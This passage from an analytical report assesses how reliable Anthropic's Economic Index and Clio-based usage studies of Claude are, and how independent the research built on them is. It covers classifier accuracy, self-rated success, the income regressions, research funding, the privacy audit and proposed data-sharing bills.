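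"Acceptable" is also a generous standard because O\*NET contains so many near-duplicates. The check with 2.8 million conversations gives a better idea of how stable the labels are. Handa and colleagues compared its results with those of the main analysis, using a correlation in which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The lowest values were 0.95 for broad occupational categories, 0.70 for occupations and 0.47 for tasks. Part of the disagreement over tasks comes from the check itself, which assigned one task to each group of conversations and used a different sample. Even so, the total for computing jobs is much more reliable than the total for one debugging task.

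OpenAI and Microsoft use broader activities, which are less detailed but should be less prone to this problem. Observed exposure is more prone to it because Anthropic calculates it from individual tasks. If Claude assigns many conversations to a network technician's debugging task when a software tester's would fit equally well, the technician's exposure goes up and the tester's goes down.

The labels for automation and augmentation were more reliable, with human raters agreeing with 90.7% of them. If every error had gone in the same direction, the true share of conversations that were augmentation could have been 48% or 66% rather than the reported 57%. Many errors probably cancel out. A constant error rate also does little to distort a trend, but a change in how the classifier assigns labels can make a trend appear where none exists.

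In June 2026, Anthropic gave a request to make an email more casual as an example of a feedback loop, but this looks like task iteration under the 2025 definitions. If the classifier now follows the newer example, ordinary editing has moved from augmentation to automation, and the automation share would rise even if nobody changed how they used Claude. Anthropic could settle this by running the old and new instructions on the same conversations and publishing the difference.

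Claude's ratings of its own success are more doubtful than its classifications of tasks. Anthropic gets the ratings by asking Claude questions about transcripts. A transcript may show a user thanking Claude, but it won't show a bug that a colleague finds the next day. If Claude misunderstood a tax rule while answering, it may well misunderstand the rule again when judging the answer, and record a success. Claude may also miss real successes, because satisfied users often leave without replying.

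Time saved is even harder to judge, because the transcript doesn't show how long the person would have needed alone. Claude's estimates for Claude.ai tasks average 3.1 hours alone and 15 minutes with help, which Anthropic's productivity formula converts to a gain of ln(12.4), or about 2.5. If people would have needed only half as long alone, the gain falls to about 1.8, more than a quarter less. Correcting a systematic error of that size would noticeably lower the national estimate. Researchers could detect such an error by timing people on a sample of the tasks, but not by checking more transcripts with the same model.

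OpenAI's researchers have a similar problem, since they used GPT-5 to rate how satisfied ChatGPT's users were. The first Index paper has a smaller example of a model's habits affecting the results. Active listening was the second most common skill in the conversations, and Handa and colleagues attributed this to Claude's tendency to rephrase requests and ask clarifying questions.

### National income and Claude use

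Outsiders can also question what Anthropic infers from its data. In January 2026, the company wrote that GDP per capita still explained uneven adoption worldwide well, and that 1% higher GDP per capita was associated with about 0.7% more Claude use per person. Strauss (2026) tested this in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, using Anthropic's published data, and released the code.

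Anthropic fitted a single line through 114 countries. Its slope was an elasticity of 0.69, meaning that 1% higher income went with about 0.69% higher use. Strauss, of the AI Disclosures Project, divided the countries by income into three groups of 38 and estimated a separate elasticity for each. It was 0.76 for low-income countries, 0.44 for middle-income countries and 0.63 for high-income countries.

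The difference is large in practice. Strauss's middle group runs from South Africa to Poland, which is about four times as rich per head. With a slope of 0.69, Poland should use Claude about 2.7 times as much per person as South Africa, compared with only about 1.9 times as much with a slope of 0.44.

Strauss also argues that Anthropic was too confident in its estimate of the global slope, which had an interval of 0.61 to 0.77. Strauss used partial pooling, which estimates a slope for each group but pulls it toward the average, most strongly where the data are weak. This gave a wider interval, from 0.33 to 0.74.

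This correction is useful because it shows that a single global number hides differences between groups of countries. But some of Strauss's conclusions go further than the slopes allow. Strauss writes that middle-income countries are adopting AI beyond what their wealth predicts, but a flatter slope means only that income differences within the group matter less. The poorer countries in the group could be above Anthropic's line and the richer ones below it. A flatter slope also does not by itself refute the claim that income explains use well, because that depends on how close countries lie to the line. Strauss's wider interval still contains 0.69.

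Strauss recommends that middle-income countries invest in education and digital infrastructure rather than wait to grow richer. A comparison of countries at one moment can't show that such investment would raise adoption, though the advice may still be good. Strauss makes the same kind of objection to Anthropic's Peter McCrory, who told the Financial Times that living standards could diverge if productivity gains appeared in the places that adopted AI early. Strauss points out that the regression doesn't measure AI's effect on productivity.

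Both analyses also treat Claude use as a measure of AI adoption. A country where most people prefer ChatGPT or a local model will look like a slow adopter, and China is missing from the data. Strauss found that Israel uses Claude about three times as much as its income predicts, while the Gulf states use it less than expected. Data on Claude alone can't show whether people in the Gulf use less AI or just use other companies' products.

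### What independent sources can check

Surveys are the best check on who uses AI, because they can reach people who don't. According to the newsletter, Pew Research Center found that searching for information and work tasks were the most common uses, and that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for work. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, compares adoption in particular occupations with earlier predictions. Some of the exposure scores explained about half of the variation between occupations, but some predictions were far off. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants used AI, against a predicted 61%. The Index can't produce a rate like this, because it counts conversations and has no data on medical secretaries who never open Claude. But surveys can't follow thousands of separate tasks from month to month.

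Web traffic is useful for comparing the size of chatbots, but it can be misleading about their growth. Epoch AI, a research group, found that visits to ChatGPT's website grew about 1.5-fold in the year to November 2025, while weekly users roughly tripled over a similar period. This is probably because people moved to the phone app, which the traffic service Similarweb does not count. Visit counts also don't show what people were using the chatbots for.

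Researchers can read public conversations in full, while the Index provides only summaries, but very few public conversations are with Claude. *ShareChat* (2025) introduced a collection of chats from several companies' products, partly because earlier datasets had removed the features that distinguish one product from another. The version described in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) has 129,584 conversations, including 94,086 from ChatGPT and 911 from Claude. A task that makes up 1% of Claude use would appear in about nine of those 911. Users also published these chats themselves, presumably choosing ones they found interesting or funny. WildChat's release of 4.8 million conversations includes only ChatGPT.

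A paid panel avoids some of this selection. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 2,626 Americans who volunteered them for payment. These contain more than 1.1 million prompts, including mundane ones that people wouldn't bother to publish. People willing to sell their chat history are surely unusual in some ways, and the panel does not cover Claude. A similar panel of Claude users would be the most direct test of the Index, because researchers could label the same conversations by hand and with another company's model, then compare the results with Anthropic's.

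Anthropic accepts that neither kind of source is enough for independent research. It acknowledges that companies often analyze their data to answer their own questions, and it considers the public datasets skewed toward casual use. The public datasets also consist of people's chats, whereas API traffic runs between a business's software and Anthropic, so they can't be used to check the finding that 77% of API use is automation.

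## How can outside researchers use the data and the money, and how independent are they?

Outside researchers can study how people use Claude by downloading the totals that Anthropic publishes, or by asking Anthropic to run their questions on a sample of conversations, as three research groups did in 2026. Anthropic also pays for economic research, which doesn't have to involve Claude.

### The open datasets

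Anthropic posts the Index datasets on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share data and AI models. The files give counts and shares by O\*NET task, by automation and augmentation, and by country and US state, with separate figures for API traffic. They have no rows for individual users, so researchers can't track individual people across releases, though they can track tasks and places.

The data are most useful when another source supplies the outcome. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), for example, estimates how exposed whole economies are to AI by combining exposure scores for occupations with each country's mix of jobs. It then checks those estimates against country-level Claude use and Microsoft's figures on AI adoption.

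*Who Uses AI?* (2026) uses the Index's data to examine the Index itself. An occupation can score high because AI suits its tasks, or because many people in it happen to use Claude. If a new product attracts a different kind of customer, scores will change even though the work hasn't. The study compares how ten measures relate to the US government's employment projections for 2024 to 2034. The measures include three waves of Claude.ai data, two waves of API data and two versions of a score based on Microsoft's Copilot, one of them reweighted to match the workforce. The projections are forecasts, so agreement with them would not show that a measure predicts real job losses.

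A student could do something similar with no budget. For example, they could check whether employers stopped mentioning certain tasks in job advertisements after those tasks became more common in API traffic. They would need only the Index, for the tasks and dates, and a collection of job advertisements.

### Small grants and symposia

Anthropic (2025) launched the Economic Futures Program in June 2025, offering researchers grants of $10,000 to $50,000, plus $5,000 in API credits and advice on analyzing the Index. PhD students could apply, and Anthropic asked recipients to share their findings within six months. Albergotti reported a plan for 20 to 50 grants, which would have cost at most $2.5 million before credits. That autumn, Anthropic extended the grants to researchers in the UK and the European Union.

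It is hard to tell what the grants produced, because Anthropic does not seem to have published a list of recipients or papers, although doing so would take little effort. It planned to make the first awards in mid-August 2025, so the first findings should have appeared by about February 2026. To find out whether Anthropic paid for a study that relies on the Index, readers have to look for a disclosure in the study itself.

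The symposia are better documented. Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy hosted one in September 2025, and the London School of Economics hosted another in November. Applicants sent two- or three-page briefs with ideas that a government could adopt within 18 months. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) described nine groups of ideas from the Georgetown event, the company's Economic Advisory Council and independent researchers. Abigail Ball of the think tank American Compass proposed paying employers, perhaps $10,000 a year, to create formal trainee positions. Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning outlined a program for workers displaced by automation that could start at about $700 million a year. Lee Lockwood and Anton Korinek proposed studying taxes on computing power and on the text that AI models generate. Korinek sat on the advisory council and later worked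 on Anthropic's published scenario model.

Anthropic said at the time that these ideas were not necessarily its own positions. Some of them are now. In its Economic Policy Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) backed training grants tied to employers and tax credits for companies that retrain and keep their workers. The framework matches policies to the unemployment rate:

- At about 5%, it recommends these measures along with wage insurance and investment accounts that give people a stake in economic growth.
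- At about 10%, it adds longer unemployment benefits and monthly payments for people who have used theirs up.
- Above historical peaks, it recommends sustained income support and more public investment in work such as teaching and care. It also lists options for study, including new taxes on AI use and a universal basic income, without endorsing them yet.

Anthropic admits that the evidence for several of these policies is mixed. Wage insurance, for instance, looks promising in American research but less so in studies from Canada and Germany.

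### The $200 million fund

Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*, reported that the company announced an initial $200 million for research alongside these proposals. In July, Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) set out what the money is for. The fund will mainly test remedies, including those in the framework. Its five priorities are:

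- how employers introduce AI
- how people retrain and change jobs
- income support for displaced workers
- ways to give workers a financial stake in AI-driven growth
- public spending on jobs and services.

One suggested project is a "fire drill" in which a state rapidly expands selected training programs to see whether they would still work during a major disruption. The Index cannot provide this kind of evidence.

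Most awards will be between $5 million and $30 million, so the fund could support about 7 to 40 projects of that size. It will not directly fund anything under $1 million. Anthropic says it is moving away from small grants because it thinks it can do the most good with large projects and because it found many small grants difficult to manage. Only institutions can apply, including universities, research institutes and nonprofits with experience of large field experiments.

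The first reason is persuasive for this kind of research. A $50,000 grant would pay one person $1,000 a month for about four years, which is too little to test an income program. The second reason is an administrative problem that Anthropic could have solved by giving a university or foundation a few million dollars to distribute.

Anthropic's *Economic Futures* page now presents only the large fund. An early-career academic can lead a proposal if an institution submits it, but few universities are likely to put a new PhD in charge of a $5 million trial. Students could more realistically work on a funded project or use the free data, which Anthropic now lets people explore by asking Claude.

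Other funders still support smaller projects. The University of Pittsburgh's *SCI Researcher's Innovative Work Supported by Microsoft AI Economy Institute* (2025) describes an $80,000 fellowship for Morgan Frank, an assistant professor. OpenAI hosts visiting researchers, including PhD candidates, and runs an exchange program for outside projects. The think tank Equitable Growth funds research on AI, workers and competition, including further rounds of a national survey of AI use at work. Because it does not sell an AI model, it is a better source of money for research on whether AI companies' data can be trusted.

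### Three outside studies through Clio

In February 2026 Anthropic began working with the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic believes the three groups' studies were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains the procedure. Each group submitted a proposal and a set of facets, or questions for Claude. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team helped word the facets and ran them on WildChat, where the researchers could compare Claude's answers with the conversations. The researchers could then revise their questions one last time before Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed them.

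Anthropic then ran each study on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai, and METR studied Claude Code. Anthropic's staff checked every cluster description before giving the researchers the results. The researchers had about 60 days to analyze them and share a draft, and Anthropic asked them to correct some descriptions of its methods.

The trial on WildChat was an imperfect substitute for testing on Claude conversations. Anthropic's own researchers refine their questions on those conversations over several weeks, but for outside researchers, a privacy review of each attempt would have taken too long. Some questions that worked well on WildChat's more casual chats produced misleading categories when applied to Claude conversations.

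The contracts let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Anthropic removed or redacted a small part of each study's open-ended results.

| Study | Clusters removed or redacted | Conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
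| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Oxford's figures leave out an entire facet that Anthropic deleted because it suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading descriptions. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, the Stanford paper, says Anthropic also removed conversations that broke its usage policies, but Anthropic says it shared most descriptions of misuse and withheld only those that showed how users had got around its safeguards. If Anthropic is right, the data are more useful for studying misuse than the paper implies.

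### What the researchers found

The Stanford researchers used 17 facets to study what was at stake in people's tasks, who led the work, what people learned and where things went wrong. Claude judged the stakes by whether someone could undo the result, who would see it and how much damage an error could do. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* found that 44% of the tasks were "consequential" and another 12% were "high stakes". Legal and financial guidance ranked highest, with about 24% of its conversations in the top category. People also worked harder when more was at stake: high-stakes conversations averaged 12.4 turns, against 6.5 for the least important ones, and people were less likely to use Claude's answer unchanged.

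Anthropic overstated the share of Claude conversations that involve consequential tasks when it summarized it as over half. The 56% figure covers only conversations that Claude could assess, and 34% of conversations had no task to act on. The share of all conversations is therefore about 37% (0.56 × 0.66), which is still large.

The Stanford team also found that the person led the work in 72% of conversations and that Claude worked mostly alone in 18%. The Index had counted 45% of Claude.ai conversations as automation in November 2025. Both sets of figures come from users of the same website, labeled by the same system about six months apart, so much of the difference probably comes from the definitions. Someone who gives a precise instruction and takes the result may count as leading the work under Stanford's definition but as automating it under Anthropic's.

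Stanford's labels need more testing. For each facet, the researchers compared Claude's answers with their own on ten WildChat conversations. Agreement began at 56%, and they rewrote the instructions until it reached 100% on the same ten. A classifier that is right only 75% of the time would get all ten right in about 6% of attempts (0.75¹⁰), and repeated revision makes a perfect score much easier to reach. Anthropic also warns that Clio's published accuracy figures apply to conversation topics, not to judgments about behavior or emotion.

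Oxford and METR had released only early results by August 2026. The Oxford group found that users were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back more when it refused or disagreed. METR compared the time coding tasks took using AI to Claude's guesses of how long they would have taken without it, and found larger time savings with newer models. Claude's guesses also correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. This is mildly reassuring for the Index's productivity estimates, which depend on similar guesses, but a correlation cannot rule out a consistent error. If Claude guessed twice the true time for every task, the correlation would be perfect but the estimated savings would be too large.

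Anyone can now reanalyze these results, because Anthropic published the same outputs it gave the researchers. Stanford's data have 891 clusters, each with its size, a description and a breakdown by the other facets. The data cover 153 countries, so a student could check whether people bring more legal and financial questions to Claude in countries with fewer lawyers. But the breakdowns compare only two facets at a time, so the student could not also check whether those questions were higher-stakes in such countries. The data will also have gaps for small countries, because Anthropic withholds small groups.

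The open-ended descriptions can mislead researchers. If they ask what Claude did wrong, Claude will find something in nearly every conversation unless "nothing" is an option. It also tends to exaggerate, and may describe ordinary agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters, so small differences in cluster size may mean nothing. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is.

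### The privacy audit

Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave them to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, with two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users. The Imperial team could not identify anyone or find a breach of the privacy standard Anthropic had written. The team did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic did not count this as a breach, since it exposed no identifiable person or organization.

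This is good evidence that the published descriptions protect users, and it could have justified releasing slightly more detail. Anthropic instead plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which will hide more of the uncommon uses that researchers might want to find early.

### How independent were the studies?

The researchers chose their own questions, and their contracts explicitly let them publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic. The public release also lets others challenge their conclusions. Many studies that use company data have fewer such protections.

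But Anthropic controlled nearly everything that happened before the analysis. It chose groups it knew and trusted, paid for the runs, carried them out and had the final say on which data to share. Working with familiar partners makes sense in a first trial, but a group that hopes for a second study has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. There is no sign that Anthropic pressured anyone. Wider access will be a better test of independence, especially if it includes the company's critics. For now, interested researchers can fill out a form.

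The exclusion of business customers matters more for economic policy, because many effects on jobs could begin with API traffic. Anthropic left out Team, Enterprise and API data, so the pilot could not test the high automation figure for API traffic.

Outsiders also could not read the conversations. A researcher who suspected that Claude was labeling routine contract edits as high-stakes work could not check by reading a few. Full access would fix this, but it would let strangers read about people's illnesses, debts and legal troubles, often without their agreement. Anthropic could solve much of the problem with less loss of privacy by asking some users for permission to show their conversations to researchers, or by having another company's model label the same conversations on Anthropic's servers and publishing how often the two models' labels differed.

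The money creates a different conflict of interest, because Anthropic sells Claude, argues for particular policies and now funds research into whether those policies work. It has also given $40 million to Public First Action, an advocacy group. Albergotti notes that critics accuse the company of using safety and regulation to gain power and raise its valuation. However, Anthropic's framework considers taxes on AI use that would cost the company money.

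A university running a randomized trial of wage insurance has many ways to protect its results from a funder, but the choice of what to study is harder to protect, and the research agenda names no outside panel to make that choice. Anthropic benefits if research suggests that society can cope with rapid automation. In its framework, Anthropic says it would support rules to slow the displacement of workers if unemployment reached about 10%, provided they applied to every company. Yet none of the fund's five priorities includes a direct test of such rules, and the closest is research on tax credits for keeping workers. Anthropic welcomes proposals outside its priorities, so funding a study of slower deployment would be a good early test of the fund's independence.

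### Proposals for public data

Anthropic's framework also calls for laws requiring AI companies, including Anthropic, to report how people use their models and how this affects workers. The closest bill in the US Congress, the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (Warner and Budd, 2026; listed by FedScoop as S.4476), is weaker. It would allow, but not require, AI companies and their large customers to give usage data to the Labor Department, which would publish combined figures in a public database.

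The figures would cover broad types of task by place, age group and date. Age would be a valuable addition because there is evidence that the youngest workers are having the most trouble getting hired. Combining several companies' data would also reduce the reliance on data from Claude's users.

But sharing would be voluntary, and the bill would bar federal agencies from holding a refusal against a company. The data would be at least 91 days old. The government could not reveal which company had supplied which figures, so researchers could not use the database to check the Index or compare Claude with ChatGPT. If a company with many programmers among its users started sharing data, coding could appear to surge across the country. The Labor Department could seek a court order over deliberate misrepresentation, but the bill gives it no power to inspect the conversations behind a company's figures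 or repeat the company's calculations.

Other bills would collect different evidence. Chicago Policy Review's *Is AI Killing Jobs?* describes a proposal by Warner and Senator Josh Hawley that would require certain employers to report quarterly how many layoffs, new hires and unfilled positions were substantially due to AI. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* questions whether anyone can measure AI's role in such changes reliably. A manager who leaves a job empty after a bad year and a new software purchase may not know which was the cause. A bill described by Senator Banks's office (2026) would create a research hub in the Labor Department and encourage companies to share data on their use of AI. The AI DATA Act, summarized by Senator Kelly's office (2026), would strengthen federal labor surveys.

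None of these four bills would require an AI company to hand over usage data. A stronger law could treat that data the way the US government treats confidential tax and business records, which approved researchers can analyze in secure facilities but can't take away. Conversations would be harder to protect because people reveal so much in them, but a statistical agency could start with the totals and the labeling instructions, and check a small sample of conversations itself.
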